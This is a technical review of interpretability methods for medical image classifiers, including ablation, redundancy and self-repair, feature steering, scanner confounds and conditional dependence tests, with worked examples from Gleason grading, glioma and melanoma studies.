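Suppose two units, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 when a tumour has a certain clinical feature and both 0 when it doesn't. One network takes the larger of the two and computes the score $z = 4\max(a,b) - 2$. Another adds them and computes $z = 2a + 2b - 1$. Each labels a tumour positive if its score is above 0. These are the scores for a tumour with the feature:

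| Removed | Maximum network | Sum network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 |
| $a$ | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | 2 | 1 |
| Both | −2 | −1 |

In both networks, removing one unit changes no label, but removing both makes the network miss every tumour with the feature. An experimenter who removed one unit at a time and looked only at the labels would wrongly conclude that neither network uses the feature. Recording the scores would correct this mistake for the sum network, where each removal lowers the score by 2. It would not help with the maximum network, where either unit alone is enough for a positive call and the score doesn't change until both are removed.

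An interaction term measures how far a joint removal differs from the sum of its parts. If $D$ is the fall in the score after a removal, then

$$I(a,b) = D(a,b) - D(a) - D(b)$$

This is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 for the maximum network and 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 for the sum network. A positive value means that either unit can substitute for the other. The value is negative when the network needs both units, as with $z = 4\min(a,b) - 2$, where removing either unit or both lowers the score by 4.

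It is better to calculate the interaction from scores than from recall. In the sum network, removing either unit alone leaves recall unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 100 points. This gives an interaction of 100 points, which comes entirely from the threshold because the units' contributions to the score add up.

### The cost of removing units together

With $n$ candidate units there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets, so 20 candidates give 190 pairs and over a million sets. Testing every pair isn't enough either, because if the maximum network had a third copy of the information, removing any two units would still leave the score at 2.

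*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes a common shortcut. Its language model had 1,300 units, which form about 844,000 pairs and 365 million triplets. The researchers removed each unit alone, ranked the units by the damage this caused, and then removed the top 1 to 10 together. This works when removing each unit alone causes some damage, as in the sum network. But removing only one of two identical units causes no damage, so both would rank at the bottom and never be part of a joint removal.

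Grouping units by what they respond to is safer. An experimenter studying cribriform glands could remove every learned feature whose activation follows the pathologist's outlines, including those that didn't change the prediction when removed alone. Erasing the concept from a whole layer, as LEACE does, has a similar purpose and doesn't require searching through subsets, but it can also remove other information the classifier needs.

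### The dispute over selective units

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) seemed to show through ablation that the units people found easiest to interpret were unimportant. The researchers set units to zero one at a time in three image networks and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. The correlation was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits. In a network for small photographs in ten classes it was −0.428, so selective units mattered less than the others, mainly because of the early layers. In a larger network with 1,000 classes, selective units were no more important than the rest. The researchers warned that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

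They had measured the damage over all classes together. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that this average hides large losses in single classes. They studied AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 losses must be partly due to chance, but the largest loss was smaller when they removed random directions from the same layer instead.

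The reply shows that an unchanged overall accuracy is weak evidence about accuracy on individual classes. It doesn't establish that selectivity is a good guide to importance, since Barrett and colleagues found that selectivity correlated only weakly even with the loss in the worst-affected class.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units jointly, each time adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random sets had almost no effect. If they chose the units and measured the losses on the same images, the losses are somewhat overstated. Even so, classes clearly depended on groups of units more than removing single units would reveal.

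The 2019 digit experiment by Meyes and colleagues had a similar result for pairs. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reports that removing two units often did more damage than the two single removals added together, which is a positive interaction.

Amjad and colleagues ranked units by how much information their activations carry about the class, then removed more and more of them. When they ranked all layers together, the most informative units did not appear especially important, as Morcos and colleagues had also found. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative units generally harmed performance most, at least in networks with ReLU units. Units in early layers carry little information about the class individually, but all later layers depend on them. Units in later layers carry more but often duplicate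 one another. Combining the layers therefore hides the trend within each layer, an example of Simpson's paradox. The trend was less clear in networks with other activation functions or with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training.

One layer of 500 units was highly redundant. The researchers had to remove about 250 of its most informative units before the network could no longer classify images, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Someone could have removed the other 150, seen no effect, and concluded that the network did not use what those units respond to.

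*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that the results in this dispute could conflict because the studies relied on removing single units. Differences in training may also have contributed. The common training technique of dropout switches off random units at each step, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying information to several units. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, removing a single unit there reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by much less than it did without dropout. The network's overall accuracy was only 2% lower than without dropout, so it still recognised scenes, but with information spread over more units.

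Removing units may also affect more accurate networks less. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy as units were removed than the five that did worst. One would therefore expect removing one unit from a good tumour classifier to have only a small effect, whichever features the classifier uses.

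Removing many units at once can also leave the cause of a small effect unclear. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed a random half of the units in a layer and averaged the results over 100 such removals. In their digit network, accuracy fell most for the digit 7 and least for the digit 3. They suggest that the network may use fewer units to represent the 3 or may represent it more redundantly.

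### Compensation by later layers

A network can also compensate for a removal through units that do little in normal operation. The maximum network could work this way. It could have a later unit $r = \text{ReLU}(b - a)$ and compute the score as

$$z = 4(a + r) - 2$$

because $a + r$ equals $\max(a,b)$. On a tumour with the feature, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so $r$ is 0. After the removal of $a$, $r$ rises to 1 and the score stays at 2. If the experimenter holds $r$ at its original value of 0, the same removal lowers the score to −2. The direct contribution of $a$ is therefore 4, and the response of $r$ replaces all of it.

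Researchers call this self-repair and have studied it mainly in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer, which moves information between words, was removed, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. The study also found late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely next word. If such a layer lowers the score less when it receives less evidence, the score partly recovers without any backup copy.

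*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in the model Pythia-1B for individual attention heads, the parts that make up an attention layer. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output on other text, and calculated self-repair as the difference between the direct contribution lost and the actual fall in the score. To avoid measuring noise, they averaged this difference over the 2% of words or word fragments where the head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect. Some of these heads were in the last layer, which has no attention or processing layers after it, so self-repair doesn't always require another component to take over.

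The evidence from image classifiers is much more limited. Meyes and colleagues removed half the units in the first layer of a network for handwritten Japanese characters and examined the activations in later layers. One class lost 30.9 points of accuracy and another only 0.4. The researchers think the damage to the first class grew from layer to layer, which is the opposite of self-repair. They inferred this from two-dimensional maps of the activations, which leave out much detail. The class that lost 0.4 points may have needed no repair, or later layers may have repaired the damage.

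Many pathology networks are transformers, like these language models, so self-repair is plausible there too. To test for it, an experimenter can remove the feature twice, first letting the later layers respond and then holding the units that might compensate at their original activations. If the score falls only in the second case, the feature normally contributes to the prediction, but those units can compensate when it is removed.

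### Small effects in the aircraft classifier

Sharma found a large difference between removing a learned feature and altering the part of the image where it was active. Sharma chose eight SAE features that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. The tests used the 50 image patches on which each feature was most active. In the image, Sharma blurred either that patch or the block of three by three patches around it. These are the averages over the eight features:

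| Change | Fall in score of the correct class | Labels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature suppressed at its most active position | 0.007 | 0 |
| Feature suppressed everywhere | 0.098 | 0 |
| Most active patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5 |
| Block around that patch blurred | 4.503 | 22.0 |
| Random block blurred | 1.074 | 4.5 |

The gap between 0.098 and 4.503 doesn't directly measure redundancy, because blurring the block changes nearly a fifth of the picture, including parts of the aircraft to which the feature doesn't respond. Blurring also produces an unusual image, though the random block gives some idea of how much that matters.

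Self-repair probably doesn't explain why suppressing a feature has little effect. The SAE works on the last activations before the classifier averages over 49 positions and calculates the class scores, so little of the network is left to compensate. The features' contributions should therefore be roughly additive, as in the sum network. If so, suppressing about 35 features of average effect would match the difference between blurring the chosen block and blurring a random one. Sharma likewise concludes that the evidence is probably spread over many features and positions, and suggests removing groups of related features.

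The score can also change without changing the label. Suppressing a feature everywhere reduced the correct class's lead over its closest rival by 0.113, which lowers the odds between them by about 11%. A drop of that size rarely changes the label when the lead is large. Suppressing random features had almost no effect on the score, but most of them were probably inactive on these images. Features about as active as the ones being tested would have been a better control.

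### The surviving pattern 4 calls

When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the 34 named pattern 4 features from the input of their Gleason grading network, about half of the pattern 4 predictions did not change, a much larger share than for the other two patterns. They point out that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three, that glomeruloid glands have no named features, and that part of the evidence lies in unnamed features.

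The share of the input that comes from named features doesn't explain the difference. When features are weighted by how strongly the grading network's first layer responds to them, the named ones make up 37% of the input on tokens called pattern 3, 39% on pattern 4 and 41% on pattern 5.

Glomeruloid glands are probably too rare to account for half the calls. At least two of the three readers agreed on them in at most 1,362 tokens, compared with at least 3,956 for each kind of growth that the researchers later used. If the proportions are similar in biopsies, glomeruloid glands make up at most about 15% of pattern 4 tissue.

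Poorly formed and fused glands are a better candidate. Their named features locate them with an AUROC of only 0.759, compared with 0.899 for cribriform glands and 0.921 for well-formed ones. This may be because the named features cover only part of what the readers outlined, and the grading network gets the rest from unnamed features. The category may also be too broad or vague for readers to mark consistently, which would have made it hard to find features for it by training the SAE on their outlines.

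The network may also use pattern 4 partly as a default. When the researchers removed the features for well-formed glands, pattern 4 calls rose, so the network seems to make some of these calls because evidence for pattern 3 is missing. Removing the positive evidence for pattern 4 would not eliminate such calls.

If the cribriform features and those for poorly formed and fused glands were copies of each other, removing both sets would lose more calls than the two separate removals added together. The joint loss was instead 48.7 points, compared with separate losses of 32 and 33, which gives an interaction of about −16 points. This is weak evidence against redundancy, because the features that the two sets share lower the interaction and because the calls depend on a threshold. The experiment also doesn't test whether unnamed features duplicate the named ones.

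To find out, an experimenter could select the unnamed features most closely associated with pattern 4, remove them alone and then together with the named ones, and measure the average pattern 4 probability after each removal. If the unnamed features are backup copies, removing them alone should lower the probability only slightly, and removing both sets should lower it by much more than the sum of the two separate drops. If they respond to other forms of pattern 4, the drop from removing both sets should roughly equal that sum when averaged over all the tissue. If the network uses pattern 4 as a default, many pattern 4 calls should remain even after both sets are removed.

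Repeating the removal on samples with pathologists' outlines would also help show where the calls stay the same. If most of the unchanged calls are in poorly formed glands, the named features for that growth are probably incomplete. If many are in clear cribriform glands, redundancy or a default is more likely. Until someone does this, an incomplete set of named features and a partial default seem the most plausible explanations, and the unchanged calls are not evidence that the network ignores gland shape.

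### What a null result needs

A null result needs a positive control, which is a removal by the same method that should change the prediction and does. In the Gleason network, the loss of nearly all pattern 3 calls can serve as one, because it shows that setting features to zero at that point can stop the network from calling a pattern. A stricter control for a skin classifier would be to remove the border feature from a copy trained on images in which only the border distinguishes melanomas from moles. If recall doesn't fall, the method could also miss reliance on the border in the original classifier.

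The experiment must also include enough patients. If the removal changes no label in $n$ independent patients, the 95% upper limit for the true rate of change is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the removal changes no labels in 50 patients, it could still change up to about 6% of labels in the wider population. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 patients with no changes. Sharma's 50 patches for each feature would leave the same 6% limit, even if they came from independent images.

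Usually some labels change in both directions. Suppose a removal turns 6 correct labels into errors and 4 errors into correct labels among 200 glioma patients. Recall falls by 1 point, and the approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{6-4}{200} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{6+4}}{200} = 0.010 \pm 0.031$$

The true change could be anything from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 4. If the experimenter decided in advance that only a loss of 5 points or more would matter, this is a useful null result. With the same proportions among 50 patients, the interval would extend to a loss of about 7 points, so a loss that matters could not be ruled out.

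The experimenter then has to simultaneously remove all the learned features that carry the clinical feature. Afterwards, a new probe trained on the altered activations should no longer detect the clinical feature on new images. In a U-Net, some connections carry activations from early layers directly to late ones, so removing features in the middle of the network may leave another route open. The experimenter has to close that route too, for example by removing the features before the activations branch.

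Removing the margin completely could still leave glioma recall unchanged if the network can recognise the same tumours by the swelling around them. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test on gliomas without swelling, or remove both features and calculate the interaction. If recall also holds on gliomas without swelling, with an interval that excludes a loss of 5 points, and the positive control works, the experimenter can conclude that the network doesn't need the margin to recognise gliomas like these.

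## What must be added before a feature counts as internalised

Removing the learned features for cribriform glands can show that a Gleason grading network relies on them for a given set of slides. To show that the network has internalised cribriform glands, an experimenter also needs evidence that the features respond to the glands themselves and that the network still uses them on other slides. This evidence requires other kinds of test, several of which don't involve removing features.

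### Adding the feature

To test whether a feature is sufficient, the experimenter has to add it to images that lack it. HIPPO does this by adding real tumour tiles, but each tile also contains other features. *SCALE* presents a method that edits selected tiles towards a chosen pattern and leaves most of the slide unchanged.

The researchers start from an attention-based slide classifier and an SAE, both trained on UNI2-h activations. To make a normal slide look like a tumour slide, they choose the SAE feature whose average activation, weighted by the classifier's attention, is furthest above normal in tumour slides. They find the ten training tiles on which this feature is most active and average the complete SAE codes of those tiles, which gives a prototype $p$. Each selected tile, with code $z$, then moves most of the way towards the prototype:

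$$z' = (1-s)\,z + s\,p$$

The steering strength $s$ is usually 0.9. The researchers decode $z'$ and mix the result with the tile's original activations in a ratio of 1 to 9. A diffusion model, a network that generates images, produces a new tile from the mixture. UNI2-h encodes the new tile, and the classifier scores the slide again.

When the researchers tried the simpler method of raising only the chosen feature, they often got unrelated changes in the tissue or visible artefacts. A likely reason is that one SAE feature describes only part of a pattern. If a tile of normal colon gets a strong feature for tumour glands while its features for normal glands stay active, the combination is unlike any real tissue. The prototype avoids this by also setting the features that usually accompany the chosen one.

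This makes the images more realistic but the test less specific. Take an invented code with only three features:

| | Cribriform glands | Dark nuclei | Blue staining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tile | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prototype | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Edited tile, $s = 0.9$ | 5.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

If the ten tiles behind the prototype came from a laboratory that stains strongly, the edit adds strong staining along with the glands. An experimenter could check this by repeating the edit with the prototype's entry for cribriform glands set to zero. If the prediction changed just as much, the glands would not be the cause.

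The researchers tested nine changes of class on 134 slides. The probability of the target class generally rose as they edited more tiles, but at very different rates. For colon tissue edited from normal to tumour, it came close to 1 once they had edited about 6% of the tiles. For prostate tissue edited from pattern 4 to pattern 5, it passed 0.9 after about 1%. For head and neck tumours edited from negative to positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), it passed 0.5 only after half the tiles and reached only about 0.7 after all of them. The chosen pattern may be only part of what the HPV classifier uses, or the edit may have reproduced it poorly.

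As a control, the researchers edited randomly chosen tiles instead of those with the most attention. This tests whether the location of the edit matters, but leaves open whether the specific pattern does. Steering towards the prototypes of unrelated features would have tested that, much as a matched random removal does in ablation. The HPV results partly make up for the lack of this control, because edits in the opposite direction brought the probability of "HPV-negative" close to 1. General disturbance might push a classifier towards one of the two classes, but is unlikely to push it towards both.

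The generator works from UNI2-h activations, so its tiles might also contain something that UNI2-h detects and a pathologist would not. To check this, six pathologists compared edited images with the originals without knowing which was which. They chose the edited image as the better match for the target class in 58 of 60 assessments. This suggests that the edits were visible to experts and went in the intended direction, though choosing the better of two images is an easy task.

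### The same features at another hospital

Slides from another hospital may lack the confounders of the original collection. Zafeiriou and colleagues applied their cribriform features, without retraining, to image patches from a second hospital. They scored each patch by the share of it that the features marked as cribriform. This score separated patches with cribriform glands from all others with an AUROC of 0.849. The 95% interval is wide (0.723 to 0.984) because the patches came from only 21 patients.

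That figure somewhat overstates how well the label fits the features. Many of the patches without cribriform glands contain no pattern 4 at all, so a feature for pattern 4 in general would also score well. Among pattern 4 patches alone, the AUROC was 0.789, with an interval from 0.629 to 0.963. The features probably distinguish cribriform glands from other forms of pattern 4 at the second hospital, but how well is uncertain.

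A network can also detect a feature without relying on it. The researchers report removal results only for slides from the original collection. On slides from the second hospital, the features still detected the glands, but the grading network was less accurate, with a Dice score for pattern 4 of 0.658, compared with 0.794 on the original slides. Repeating the removal on the second hospital's slides would show whether the network still used the features.

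### The same slides on another scanner

A comparison between hospitals changes the patients, the staining and the scanner at once. Scanning the same glass slides on several machines is a cleaner test because only the scanner changes. Zafeiriou and colleagues did this with their separate collection of biopsies. They measured agreement on the Grade Group with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

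| Scanner | Agreement with pathologist 1 | Agreement with pathologist 2 | Agreement with the network's grade from the Leica scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | 0.804 | 0.746 | – |
| Grundium | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| Hamamatsu | 0.660 | 0.634 | 0.741 |

On one biopsy, the network gave a Gleason score of 4 + 5 from the Leica scan, 5 + 4 from the Grundium scan and 4 + 4 from the Hamamatsu scan. The first two scores fall in Grade Group 5, where all three pathologists had put the biopsy, but the last falls in Grade Group 4. All three scans showed the same glands, so the network's grade depends on more than gland shape.

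The named features accounted for 38% of the activation on tumour tokens in the Leica and Grundium scans, but only 31% in the Hamamatsu scans. They may therefore respond more weakly to the same glands on that machine. The usual checks on an SAE would not have revealed this, since the number of active features and the reconstruction error hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the problem arises in UNI2-h, before the SAE, because a grading network without the SAE was also less accurate on the Hamamatsu scans.

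### Heatmaps on the tumour, errors on a new source

A classifier's heatmaps can highlight the tumour even when the classifier performs poorly on scans from a new source. In *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained six networks to distinguish gliomas, meningiomas, pituitary tumours and healthy brains, using scans from four public collections. ShuffleNetV2, a small network, was the most accurate at 98.4%. Its heatmaps highlighted the irregular margins of gliomas, meningiomas near the skull and the region of the sella, as a radiologist might hope. When the researchers tested the networks on a collection kept out of training, ShuffleNetV2 reached only 66.2%, and the best of the six reached 78.4%.

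A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not which property of them the classifier used. A glioma's infiltrating margin, brightness and interior texture are all found in the same region. A classifier that used only brightness could therefore produce the same heatmap as one that used the margin, but could fail on scans with different contrast.

The experiment doesn't prove that this happened. Gupta and Gupta described heatmaps from selected examples but did not measure how much they overlapped the tumours. Before they removed duplicates, the collection they held out supplied about 35,500 of the roughly 49,200 images, so the networks they tested on it had trained on far fewer scans. Each of the other three collections lacked at least one class, so a scan's source was a clue to its diagnosis. A network that learned this clue would do badly on a new source even if it also used the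 tumour's margin.

### Suppressing features tied to the scanner

If a classifier depends on traces of the scanner, removing them should do little harm on familiar images and help on unfamiliar ones. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on prostate cancer samples. The model predicted whether the cancer would return within five years rather than classifying the tumour, but the method would apply to either task.

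Witte and colleagues scanned the same 8,141 samples on two machines and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 3,840 features on the activations. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the machines apart from these features, and used its weights to rank the features from most to least indicative of the second machine. They set features to zero, starting from the top of the list, and trained a relapse classifier on the rest, using scans from the first machine only. They tested it on both machines and on four other versions of the data, made with different tissue preparation or scanning.

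| Input to the relapse classifier | AUROC, the two machines | AUROC, four unseen versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All SAE features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

Removing 256 features hardly changed the result on unseen versions. The result improved only after the removal of 3,500 features, more than nine-tenths of the total, and the gain was small. On one of the four versions, the classifier with 3,500 features removed still did worse than the one trained on the original activations (0.586 against 0.605).

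The gain is also hard to attribute to the loss of scanner information. The ranking put the second machine's features at the top, so removing the highest-ranked features left the 340 that most strongly indicated the first machine. With so few inputs, the classifier may have overfitted the training data less. Removing 3,500 features at random would help to separate these explanations. Witte and colleagues report random removals for a measure of how the samples cluster, but not for relapse prediction.

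They also trained a new classifier after each removal, so the experiment has the limitation of remove and retrain. To test an existing tumour classifier, an experimenter should remove the scanner features at test time and check whether recall falls on the familiar machine. If it falls sharply, and removing equally active random features does not have this effect, the classifier was probably using the scanner as well as the tumour.

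### Measuring dependence without an intervention

Some clinical features are hard to add or remove. Erasing a mole's asymmetry, for example, would mean redrawing the mole. *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features and bias* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by leaving the images and networks unchanged. It tests whether a classifier's output still varies with a feature once the true diagnosis is taken into account.

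The diagnosis matters because melanomas tend to be asymmetric, and any accurate classifier gives melanomas higher scores. Asymmetry would therefore correlate with the score even in a classifier that used only colour. Reimers and colleagues compare lesions with the same diagnosis instead. If $X$ is the feature, $Y$ the diagnosis and $\hat Y$ the classifier's output, they test for

$$X \not\perp \hat Y \mid Y$$

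which means that $X$ and $\hat Y$ are dependent given $Y$. In the simplest version, they subtract the average for the diagnosis from both quantities and correlate what is left. Suppose melanomas have an average asymmetry of 1.5 and an average score of 0.8. A melanoma with an asymmetry of 2 and a score of 0.9 contributes the pair 0.5 and 0.1. If melanomas that are more asymmetric than average also tend to score higher than average, the correlation is positive. The researchers shuffled the values a thousand times and counted the correlation as significant if it exceeded 99% of the shuffled ones. They added two tests that can detect nonlinear relations and went by the majority of the three.

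Four features that should be irrelevant, such as the angle at which the lesion lies in the photograph, served as a check on the method. Only 2 of 92 combinations of feature and classifier were positive. Both involved the image's number in the archive. Photographs from the same source have consecutive numbers, so these two results may not be false alarms.

The main results cover nine classifiers for melanoma, six for seborrhoeic keratosis (a benign growth) and the eight class outputs of another system. In this version of the ABCD rule, D stands for dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope) rather than diameter.

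| Feature | Melanoma classifiers, of 9 | Keratosis classifiers, of 6 | Outputs of the other system, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

These counts come from the individual test results; the paper's text gives slightly higher ones for dermoscopic structures. We would expect the contrast between melanoma and keratosis if the melanoma classifiers used the ABCD rule. But the nine classifiers pair three network designs with three ways of combining predictions for altered copies of a photograph, so they are not independent confirmations. "Border" here means how compact the outline is, whereas dermatologists using this rule count the segments with an abrupt edge.

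The method assumes that the feature can be separated from everything else in the image. Suppose that, among melanomas, ragged edges and mixed colours have a correlation of 0.6, and a classifier's score depends only on mixed colours and rises linearly with them. The score then also has a correlation of 0.6 with ragged edges, so the test would indicate that the classifier uses the edges, even though smoothing them would not change the score. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful features overlap in this way. They also note that the test misses effects that change individual predictions but leave the overall distribution unchanged.

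In the test for coloured patches, more than 9,000 of the 10,000 images came from a study of moles in children, and many of those images show a patch. Children's moles look different from other benign lesions, so the score could vary with the patches among benign lesions even if the classifier ignored the patches themselves. Nauta and colleagues provided stronger evidence by pasting patches into malignant images, which changed the patch and left the lesion alone. Conditional tests are most useful for features that no one can edit, and for choosing which features to test by experiment.

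### Whether experts recognise what the network responds to

A feature that transfers well may still not be the one a pathologist has in mind. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) sought a more direct comparison in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Computational Pathology* by generating images from the network itself. Their classifier assigns colorectal tissue to nine classes. They began with a random image and adjusted it over 8,192 steps to maximise the score for one class. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, then assigned real and generated images to the nine classes.

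The researchers measured agreement among the pathologists with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs of pathologists who gave the same answer, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 for real tissue and 0.31 for the generated images. If the pathologists used all nine classes equally often, these values mean two of them agreed on about 78% of the real images and 39% of the generated ones.

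Four pathologists can agree on the wrong class, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. A low kappa doesn't show that the network lacks the right features, because maximising a score can produce an image unlike any tissue. Gustav and colleagues warn against treating such images as a faithful picture of how the network decides. The images are more useful when combined with ablation. An experimenter could remove the learned features for cribriform glands, generate the pattern 4 image again, and ask pathologists who don't know which image is which whether the glands have disappeared.

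### Stating the claim so that it can fail

With this many tests, it is easy to keep the results that fit and explain the others away. Two proposals from pathology address this. Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models with an application in computational pathology*, define an explanation as a hypothesis that connects something inside the model with the tissue sample. Their network marked regions in infrared images of tissue. They hypothesised that these regions were tumour, then tested this by staining the tissue, which didn't depend on the network.

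Schirris and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, regard a heatmap as a measurement, which becomes part of an explanation only when someone makes a claim about it. They propose testing such claims with experiments on the slide and scoring a written explanation by how well a vision-language model can use it to predict the classifier's output. A vague explanation such as "the network looks at the tumour" would score poorly because it fits almost any output.

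For cribriform glands, a claim of this kind could commit the experimenter to the following:

| Test | Predicted result | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the learned features | Pattern 4 recall falls where there are cribriform glands | It falls as much on other pattern 4 tissue |
| Add the pattern to other tissue | Pattern 4 probability rises | It rises as much when only the accompanying features are added |
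| Repeat the removal on another scanner | The effect is about the same | The effect disappears on the same slides |
| Remove features tied to the scanner | Pattern 4 recall holds | Most correct calls disappear |
| Show pathologists the most active tiles, unlabelled | They name cribriform glands | They agree on something else |

### Does internalisation require a known mechanism?

On one view, passing all five tests is enough, because "internalised" can only mean that the network uses the feature consistently under varied conditions. We judge trainee pathologists this way, by their grades on unfamiliar and difficult slides, without examining what happens in their brains. A network's internal components may also be a poor guide, since SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features, yet the SAEs in the Gleason study located most kinds of growth about equally well.

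The opposing position is that a claim about representation concerns what happens inside the network, and that two different mechanisms can pass the same tests. One network might detect holes enclosed by a continuous sheet of tumour cells, while another measures the share of white area within the tumour. Both may call the same regions cribriform on intact tissue from several hospitals. A slide on which solid tumour has torn during preparation would distinguish them, because the tears add white area but no enclosed holes. An experimenter who knew how the second network computed its feature would know to try torn tissue, whereas one who had only test results might never think of it.

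A defender of the first position can reply that torn tissue is just one more test. It is, but no one can run every test, and people usually call a feature internalised so that they can predict how the network will behave on new slides. Knowing the mechanism makes that prediction safer. This knowledge should identify which properties of the image activate the learned feature and by what route the feature affects the class score, but it doesn't have to cover the whole network.

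How much detail is needed depends on the claim. Consistent results on slides from two hospitals are enough to claim that the network recognises cribriform glands on slides from those hospitals, but claiming that a learned feature is the network's representation of cribriform glands also requires the partial mechanism. For the Gleason network, the removals provide evidence about how the features affect the score, but the only evidence about what activates the features is their match with pathologists' outlines. Editing the tissue itself would test whether the features respond to the glands or to something that usually surrounds them. For example, the holes of a cribriform gland could be filled in one at a time and the activation recorded after each change.
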